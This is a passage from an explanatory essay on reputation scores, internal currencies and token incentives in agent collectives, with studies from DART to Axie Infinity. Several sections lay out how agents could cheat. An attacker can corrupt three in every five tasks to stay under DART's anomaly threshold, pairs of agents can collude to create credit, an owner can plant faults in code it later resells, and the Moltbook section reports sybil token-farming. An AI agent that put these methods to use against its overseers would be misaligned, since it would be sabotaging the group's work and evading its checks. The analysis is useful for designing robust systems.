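*DART* tests a system that assigns work by a suitability score $\Phi$, which combines an agent's reputation with its skill match and current workload. The agent's chance of getting a task is proportional to $e^{\Phi}$. If the three factors have equal weight, an agent with a perfect reputation is at most $e^{1/3} \approx 1.4$ times as likely to get a task as an otherwise identical agent with a reputation of zero. Reputation therefore compounds very little, but it also can't do much to direct work to the best agents.

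The results fit this. In five runs with 19 agents and 150 tasks, matching by skill alone led to success in 89.1 percent of tasks. Adding reputation raised the success rate to 90.4 percent, but results typically varied by about 2 points from run to run. The full system, with workload limits, penalties and detection of unusual behavior, reached 93.3 percent.

Another simulation added three attackers that worked honestly until round 30 and then corrupted 100, 70 and 60 percent of their outputs, respectively. DART removed them 2, 11 and 20 rounds later, and didn't wrongly remove any agents. Independent checks also stopped 99.3 percent of the corrupted outputs from reaching later stages. The simulation is a weak test of building a good record and then cheating, because the attacker that corrupted everything still had its starting reputation of 0.50 when it started cheating. In the first 50 rounds,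 the three attackers received 12.4 percent of the tasks, slightly less than the 13.6 percent that random assignment would have given 3 of 22 agents.

A more careful attacker could also evade the rule for removing agents. DART gives each task an anomaly score between 0 and 1 and removes an agent when the average over its last five tasks reaches 0.65. Three ruined tasks out of five contribute at most 0.6 to the average, and good work adds very little. An attacker could therefore ruin exactly three in every five tasks without being removed. The attacker that ruined 60 percent of its tasks was presumably caught because it sometimes ruined four out of five. *DART* acknowledges that an attacker who knows the threshold might stay below it. In separate simulations, lowering the threshold to 0.35 caught attackers faster but wrongly removed 13.2 percent of honest agents.

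DART can verify every output, which few collectives can afford to do, and much of its protection comes from that.

### A flawed score that people missed

These experiments can't show how people feel about working under a score. Lix and Valentine (2020) provide the best evidence on that in *When a Bot Scores your Karma*. They spent 18 months studying a company they call FlashCo, which assembled teams from a network of freelance software developers, designers and project managers that grew to more than 800 people. They interviewed 30 people and collected chat records from 117 teams, and Lix worked at the company's headquarters for about ten hours a week.

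Every freelancer had a public score called karma. Each member of a team gained a fixed number of points when the team delivered on time and satisfied its customer, and lost points when the team failed, regardless of who was responsible. Freelancers could also ask the company to award a few points to another freelancer for helping. The giver gave up nothing, so this could have led to the kind of exchange C and D had with paid thanks, but the company kept the amounts small and had someone review the requests.

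People with more karma got more work, which earned them more karma. Project managers chose people by their scores, and many jobs required a minimum score. As one developer put it, "you get karma, you get gigs." Newcomers usually had to raise their starting score before anyone would hire them, so they did small chores for other members in exchange for points. Some people cared so much about their ranking that they worked for karma instead of money.

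The score was often wrong. If a customer forgot to mark a delivery as complete, the program treated it as late and took points from the whole team, with little chance of appeal. Freelancers complained about the bots that announced these losses, looked for loopholes and organized protests against new rules, but they rarely got the company to change anything.

Around February 2017, the company took karma offline for maintenance and didn't bring it back during the remaining 12 months of the study. It replaced karma with a system that had no public ranking. Freelancers then participated less in the network, asked and answered fewer questions in a public chat channel, and said they no longer knew how to get good jobs. Lix and Valentine conclude that karma was valuable because it reduced uncertainty. Many freelancers didn't think it measured quality accurately, but it applied the same published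 rules to everyone, and they trusted that more than a manager who might have favorites.

This is the main evidence here that a flawed score can still be useful, but it has several weaknesses. Lix and Valentine say they can't show that removing karma was the only cause of the decline. They also can't rule out that people had become used to receiving points for helping and stopped when the points did, which would be a harm caused by introducing karma. The public channel had only 53 contributors, a small part of the network, and the interviews relied on people's memories. The study also measured how involved people felt, not whether the software they wrote was any better.

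If the explanation is right, though, some defenses against gaming have a drawback that the models leave out. Hidden tests, private ratings and frequent changes to the formula make a score harder to exploit, but they also make it harder for an honest newcomer to see how to get the next job. FlashCo's freelancers put up with many wrong scores as long as they could see how to get theirs.

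## Internal currencies and the supply of tokens

With a currency, whoever pays has less afterward, whereas FlashCo's freelancers could ask the company to give a colleague karma without giving up anything themselves. If E needs B's search function for a release, E can buy it with its own credits, and B can pay C for the report that made the function possible. Each buyer has a reason to check what it is buying, and the library doesn't have to decide how to divide credit for the release.

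### The bucket brigade

In the 1980s, the computer scientist John Holland built a payment system like this for programs made up of many simple rules. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, describe how it works. Each rule has a condition, a message to post when the condition holds, and a balance of credit. The program repeats these steps:

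1. Every rule whose condition matches a message on a shared list makes a bid, which depends on its balance.
2. The highest bidders post their own messages and pay their bids.
3. The program divides these payments among the rules that were active one step earlier and set up the winners' conditions.
4. Some messages cause an action, such as moving a robot. If the action is useful, an outside critic adds credit to the rules that are active at that moment.
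5. The program removes rules that have run out of credit and replaces them with new ones, which start with some credit of their own.

The first time a chain of rules succeeds, only the last rule receives the reward. That rule can bid more the next time, which brings more credit to the rule before it, and so on. After enough successes, the first rule in the chain profits from a reward it never received directly. The method is called the bucket brigade because credit moves along the chain like buckets between people at a fire.

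Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber point out that Holland's system can create money out of nothing. Step 5 shows one way. Suppose a new rule starts with 5 credits, pays them to C for a useless message and goes bankrupt. The program replaces it with another rule that has 5 credits, and C can sell the message again.

In 1987, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a system that rules this out. Agents can pass credit to one another, but only a reward from outside can increase the total. If $w_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s balance at time $t$, $R_t$ the outside reward and $K_t$ the credit that agents use up, then

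$$\sum_i w_i(t+1) = \sum_i w_i(t) + R_t - K_t.$$

Under this rule, a sequence of actions that brings in no outside reward can't make the group richer. One agent can profit from it only if another loses at least as much, and the loser eventually runs out of credit.

### A chain of three agents

Suppose C reports the slow code, B rewrites it and E publishes the release, for which users pay 10 credits. B bids 4 credits for C's report, and E bids 8 for B's finished code. The next-highest bids are 1 credit for the report and 3 for the code. If each buyer pays its full bid to the seller, the three agents' profits add up to the 10 credits that users paid.

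Now suppose a buyer pays only the second-highest bid, but the system still gives the seller the highest one.

| Agent | Receives | Pays, with conservation | Profit | Pays, without conservation | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| E | 10 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 22 | 12 | 10 | 4 | 18 |

The system has created 8 credits. B and E could get more by never publishing the release. If each bids 8 credits for the other's latest version and nobody else bids more than 3, every sale costs the buyer 3 credits and brings the seller 8, so the pair gains 5 credits each time they trade the same code. If sales conserved credits, they would gain nothing.

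When sellers receive exactly what buyers pay, an agent's profit is any outside reward plus the price it sells the work for, minus the price it paid. This is the potential-based payment used in reward shaping, without discounting, except that buyers set the potential through the prices they pay. The chain of sales rewards C for making B's work possible, without the separate estimate of C's contribution that a difference reward would need.

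### Ownership in the Hayek machine

Conserving credit doesn't ensure that it goes to the agents that earned it. According to Kwee and colleagues, agents in Schmidhuber's system could take credit from others and use it in ways that didn't help the group. Eric Baum addressed this in the 1990s with the Hayek machine, in which one agent at a time owns the right to act. The highest bidder buys that right from the current owner, acts, collects any reward and sells the right to the next agent. Agents that grow rich enough can create new ones, but must give them starting credit from their own balances.

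Owning code discourages an agent from damaging it. If agent A buys the library's code for 10 credits and plants a fault that lowers its value to 6, A's holding loses 4 credits in value, which A can recover only by repairing the code. But this works only if buyers can see the fault. Otherwise A can sell the broken code for 10, buy it back for 6 once the fault shows, repair it and sell it for 10 again. A gains 4 credits at the expense of whoever bought the broken code.

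Baum and Igor Durdanovic tested Hayek machines on puzzles in which a program must copy a stack of colored blocks by moving blocks between three other stacks. They reported that the machine learned to solve complex versions of these puzzles. In later work, they found five rules that together could copy a stack of any height.

Kwee and colleagues tried to reproduce that later version and had much less success. When they gave their program the five rules from the start, it built stacks of 20 blocks within 800 puzzles and 30 within 1,000. When it had to find the rules itself, its stacks typically stopped at 5 blocks. Even the five-rule version was slower when agents could create exact copies of themselves, probably because the new agents kept winning the auctions and disrupting the others. The failure suggests that conservation and ownership aren't enough to keep such an economy stable, though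 it doesn't refute Baum's results, because Kwee and colleagues had changed some details, including the size of the rewards.

### Auctions in which honest bids are best

*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) replaces Baum's auction with one in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder then does best by bidding exactly what the right to act is worth to it, since bidding more risks overpaying and bidding less risks losing when the price is below that value. But if the seller receives the highest bid, the auction creates credit, as in the chain of three agents. The winner can raise its bid without paying more, which makes earlier work look more valuable than it is.

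Chang and colleagues' solution is to give every agent a copy with the same abilities. If an agent and its copy place the same value on the right to act and both bid honestly, the two highest bids are the same, so the seller receives what the buyer pays. The researchers prove that honest bidding is then a Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent bids the total reward that the group can expect if that agent acts now and the group makes the best choices afterward. The highest bidder is therefore the agent whose action is best for the group.

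There can be other equilibria. Suppose there are no copies, and the right to act is worth 1 credit to one agent and 2 to another. If the first bids 100 and the second bids 0, the first wins and pays nothing, and the second would have to pay 100 to win. Neither can gain by changing its bid, even though the right is worth more to the agent that lost. Copies discourage such bids, but the theorem doesn't show that learning agents will settle on honest ones.

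In one experiment, agents moved a marker along a row of six positions. The marker began at the left end, and the group earned 0.8 points if the marker reached the right end within 20 steps. None of the groups without copies learned the best route. Copies helped, but when the buyer paid the second-highest bid and the seller received the highest, the agent that moved the marker left still bid more than the one that moved it right. The group learned fastest with copies and a rule that the seller received what the buyer paid, the second-highest bid.

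For the library, this would mean finding at least two agents who are equally good at every job. The design also sells the right to act on everything as a single good, so B couldn't work on the search function while E edits the documentation. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, propose dividing the work into separate goods with their own owners, though they assume a method for setting the prices. They also suggest charging owners a small rent so that nobody holds on to work indefinitely.

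In this design, agents can't bid more credits than they have. Agent C may have the best plan for the search function, but without credits it can't buy the right to carry it out. How much work gets done therefore depends partly on how many credits the group has.

### How many credits a group needs

Scrip is money that a group issues for its members to use with each other. *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2007) introduces the problem with a well-known example, a baby-sitting cooperative of parents on Capitol Hill in Washington. Each coupon paid for half an hour of baby-sitting. At one point, many couples wanted to save coupons, so they stayed home and looked for chances to baby-sit. But a couple could earn coupons only when another couple went out, so everyone found it harder to save. The cooperative issued more coupons, and couples began going out again. Eventually it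 issued so many that most couples felt they had enough, and those who wanted to go out couldn't find a sitter.

In Kash, Friedman and Halpern's model, one randomly chosen agent needs a job done in each round. If it has a credit, it pays another agent to do the job. An agent with few credits volunteers for work because it might otherwise run out before its next request. An agent with many credits would have to wait a long time to spend another one, so it doesn't volunteer. Each agent therefore volunteers only when its balance is below some threshold $k$.

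If all agents have the same threshold and are otherwise alike, the share of agents with $i$ credits settles near

$$M_i = \frac{\lambda^i}{\sum_{j=0}^{k}\lambda^j},$$

where $\lambda$ takes the value that makes the average balance come out right. An agent with no credits can't pay for a job. In a large group, a request from anyone else will almost always find a volunteer, unless every agent has reached the threshold. If a job is worth $\gamma$ to the agent that requests it and costs the worker $\alpha$ in effort, the group gains on average

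$$(1-M_0)(\gamma-\alpha)$$

per round. With a threshold of 4, the formula gives these results:

| Average credits per agent | Agents with no credits | Agents unwilling to work | Requests that get done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 5% | 54% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 5% | 46% | 95% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

More money helps until everyone has enough, and then all work stops. Real agents would also lower their thresholds as money became more plentiful, because they could easily earn it back when they ran low, so work would stop before the average reached 4 credits. Kash, Friedman and Halpern call this a monetary crash. They prove that above a critical amount of money, nobody works in any equilibrium of this kind.

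The best amount of money is just below this critical point, where a small mistake does the most harm, so a designer who doesn't know the agents' preferences exactly should leave a margin. Raising the price of a job from 1 credit to 2 has the same effect as halving everyone's balance, so a designer can adjust the price instead of the money supply. If prices could move freely, extra money would probably cause inflation instead of a crash, but agents would have to negotiate prices and might speculate.

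#### Members who save, give or cheat

In a longer paper with the same title, Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012) add members who don't behave like the others. Hoarders collect credits for their own sake. They take credits out of circulation, so more of the other members run out, and the designer can make up for this by issuing more. They also prevent a crash, because somebody is always willing to work for another credit.

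Altruists work for free, which has the same effect as adding money. A few of them make everyone else better off, but with enough of them, other members have no reason to work. In one example, each altruist can do 1 percent of jobs, a job is worth 1 point to whoever requests it, and doing one costs 0.1 points. With 1,145 altruists, the chance that none of them can do a particular job is $0.99^{1145}$, or about 1 in 100,000. Each member makes one request a day and discounts the future so slightly that all its future requests together count as much as 10,000 requests today. Having credits could therefore gain a member at most

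$$10{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 0.1$$

points, which is the cost of doing a single job. The economy has crashed, but altruists still do 99,999 of every 100,000 jobs. A crash does more harm when it takes fewer altruists to discourage the other members than to do all the work.

Sybil identities bring in extra credits if every new account starts with some. Kash and colleagues therefore recommend that newcomers start with none, which also removes the gain from leaving and rejoining. But extra accounts also make it more likely that an agent gets chosen for work. Let $R$ be an agent's chance of earning a credit when it volunteers, divided by its chance of needing to spend one. In the long run, the share of its requests that the agent can pay for is

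$$\frac{R-R^{k+1}}{1-R^{k+1}},$$

or $k/(k+1)$ when $R=1$. With a threshold of 4, doubling $R$ from 0.5 to 1 raises this share from 48 to 80 percent. Doubling it again raises the share only to 97 percent. A moderate cost per account may therefore be enough to deter most members from opening many, though the temptation grows as others do it.

Sybils, the extra accounts that an agent opens, can also cause a crash. In one example without sybils, the economy crashes once the average balance passes a threshold between 10.25 and 10.5 credits. If a fifth of the agents each open one extra account, it crashes at 9.5, which would otherwise have been close to the best amount. A designer who mistakes the extra accounts for new members might issue more money and make the problem worse.

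Collusion is mostly harmless in this model. If C and D share their credits, they run out less often and can work less, which leaves more paid work for others. Members could get a similar benefit by borrowing. This differs from the collusion in earlier sections because here credits pay only for jobs that somebody wanted, at a fixed price.

The calculations help identify risks, but little evidence from real scrip systems supports them, apart from the baby-sitting cooperative. They also assume that credits are useful only within the group. If members can sell credits for dollars, they have a reason to keep earning them after they have all they need, and creating credits without useful work becomes more attractive.

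### Minting for each action or paying from a pool

A token system usually has to create new tokens to reward contributors. It can mint a fixed number for each action or divide a fixed pool among everyone who acted during a set period. The library divides a pool of 100 credits each week, and Steem's daily pool worked similarly.

Suppose members already hold 1,000 tokens, worth 1,000 credits in total, and issuing more tokens doesn't change that total value. Honest members complete 100 useful actions in a week. The library either mints 1 token per action or divides a pool of 100 tokens. Either way, the honest members receive 100 of the 1,100 tokens, worth about 91 credits. Now suppose A adds 900 fake actions.

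| | 1 token per action | Pool of 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| New tokens | 1,000 | 100 |
| Value the honest members receive | 50 credits | 9 credits |
| Value A receives | 450 credits | 82 credits |
| Value left to earlier holders | 500 credits | 909 credits |

Farming takes value from the honest members under both rules, but they lose more with the pool because A's fake actions directly reduce their share of it. When the library mints for each action, earlier holders bear most of the loss. However, only the pool limits the total loss. If A increases the fake actions to 9,000, earlier holders keep 909 credits with the pool and 99 with minting per action.

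A pool doesn't stop farming either. If anyone can join and a fake action costs 0.01 credits, farmers will keep adding actions until each one earns about that much. A pool worth 91 credits would then be split among about 9,100 actions, and the 100 useful ones would earn 1 credit in total. The honest members would probably stop working long before that. The empty packages that people published in the hope of earning tea.xyz's tokens show how many fake actions a reward can attract.

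Capping the total number of tokens also limits spending. But if the system mints tokens for each action until it reaches the cap, the rewards go to whoever acts fastest, usually a program.

### Fees, burning and delays

A fee for each action makes farming unprofitable if it exceeds the reward, but it then makes honest work unprofitable too. The library could return the fee when a reviewer accepts the work. The fee then acts as a small stake, and its effect depends on how good the reviewers are. The fee should also be set in outside money or rise with the token's price. Otherwise, a fee that deters farmers when a token is worth 1 credit may be too small to deter them when the token is worth 20.

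Burning means destroying tokens, often when members spend them on a service. It limits the supply but doesn't make farming less profitable. If the library mints 1,000 tokens a week and members burn 1,000, the supply stays constant. But if farmers collect 900 of the new tokens, the members who burned theirs have mostly paid for fake work.

Delaying the release of tokens gives the collective time to check the work it is paying for. Suppose agent A farms tokens worth 100 credits and can't sell them for a year. If there is a 60 percent chance that others will discover the fraud in that time and cancel the tokens, A can expect only 40 credits, even if the price holds. A delay would have helped SourceCred, which couldn't take back Grain that members had already sold. However, honest contributors also have to wait, and a delay without any checks only postpones the farmer's payment.

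The library could instead pay in dollars or another outside currency. It can't mint dollars, so its budget limits what it can spend, and it notices every wasteful payment immediately. Contributors also know what they will receive, but a dependable payment may attract more farmers than a token that might become worthless. The collective must also have outside money to pay with, and many projects issue tokens because they don't have any.

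### Minting tokens on Moltbook

Agents on the forum Moltbook could mint tokens just by posting a command. Outside developers introduced this system, MBC-20, which they adapted from a similar one for Bitcoin. A typical post was a line of about 80 characters that named a token and an amount, such as 100 units of CLAW. A program outside Moltbook read these posts and credited the tokens to the agents. An agent could then link a wallet and claim its tokens on the Base blockchain.

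Ayan collected 2.19 million posts from Moltbook's first 61 days, up to March 29, for *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). Token transactions made up 62.8 percent of the posts, counting some that launched tokens or registered wallets. On February 9, the busiest day, 356,484 of 371,221 posts (96 percent) were token transactions, and 73,750 agents posted for the first time.

Most of these agents took no part in conversation. Of all agents that posted, about 64 percent posted only transactions, and fewer than 4 percent posted both transactions and ordinary text. Other agents commented on 61 percent of the ordinary posts but only 8 percent of the transactions. Transactions, which nobody was meant to read, therefore account for some of the unanswered posts that other researchers found on Moltbook.

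The number of agents is also a poor guide to how many people were involved. In the forum's first nine days, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents in the Wild*, one operation posted the same CLAW command 2,411 times under 136 names. At 100 tokens per command, it would have received 241,100 tokens if the outside program credited every post.

The tokens had supply limits, so operators had a reason to mint early. This may explain why the activity rose quickly and then fell, but Ayan didn't test this explanation. By March, agents were posting about as many ordinary messages a day as transactions.

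These figures show how much minting took place, but neither study reports what the agents earned, and a token is worth only what someone will pay for it. The figures also don't show that agents decided on their own to seek money, because Moltbook doesn't verify whether an agent acts independently or a person directs it. An operator could have told thousands of agents to post the command. Ayan's study is a preprint by a single author who had extensive help from an AI assistant, but the main count is probably about right because the transactions have a fixed, easily recognized format.

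### Axie Infinity and the need for new players

In Axie Infinity, an online game by the Vietnamese company Sky Mavis, players fought battles with creatures called Axies. To start, a player normally had to buy three Axies or borrow them from an owner in return for a share of the earnings. Players who won battles received a token called Smooth Love Potion, or SLP, which they could sell for ordinary money. SLP's main use was to pay for breeding more Axies, and breeding permanently removed the spent tokens from the supply.

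New players were the main reason to breed more Axies. The demand for SLP therefore depended on how fast the game was growing, while the supply depended on how many people were already playing. Suppose each player earns 75 SLP a day, and breeding three Axies for a newcomer burns 4,500. With $N$ players, the game mints $75N$ tokens a day. To burn as many, it needs

$$\frac{75N}{4{,}500} = \frac{N}{60}$$

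new players a day. The number of players then has to grow by 1.7 percent a day, or double every six weeks. A game that began with 2.7 million players would need more than the world's population within about 16 months. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but any fixed reward per player leads to the same problem unless existing players also burn enough tokens.

SLP reached about 40 cents in July 2021. The game kept growing until November, when it had around 2.7 million players a day, but by then the price had fallen below 10 cents. Each new player added to demand once but added to supply every day after that. A general fall in cryptocurrency prices can't explain the drop between July and November, because bitcoin roughly doubled over those months. By early February 2022, SLP was worth about 1 cent, so the income of someone who earned 100 tokens a day would have fallen from about $40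 a day at the peak to about $1.

Players who sold early could make real money, but much of it came from later players who bought Axies. In February 2022, Sky Mavis warned that the game's economy could collapse and stopped awarding SLP for daily quests and for battles against the computer. The price of SLP rose briefly. By the end of March, daily players had fallen to about 1.5 million, and by summer SLP was worth less than 1 cent.
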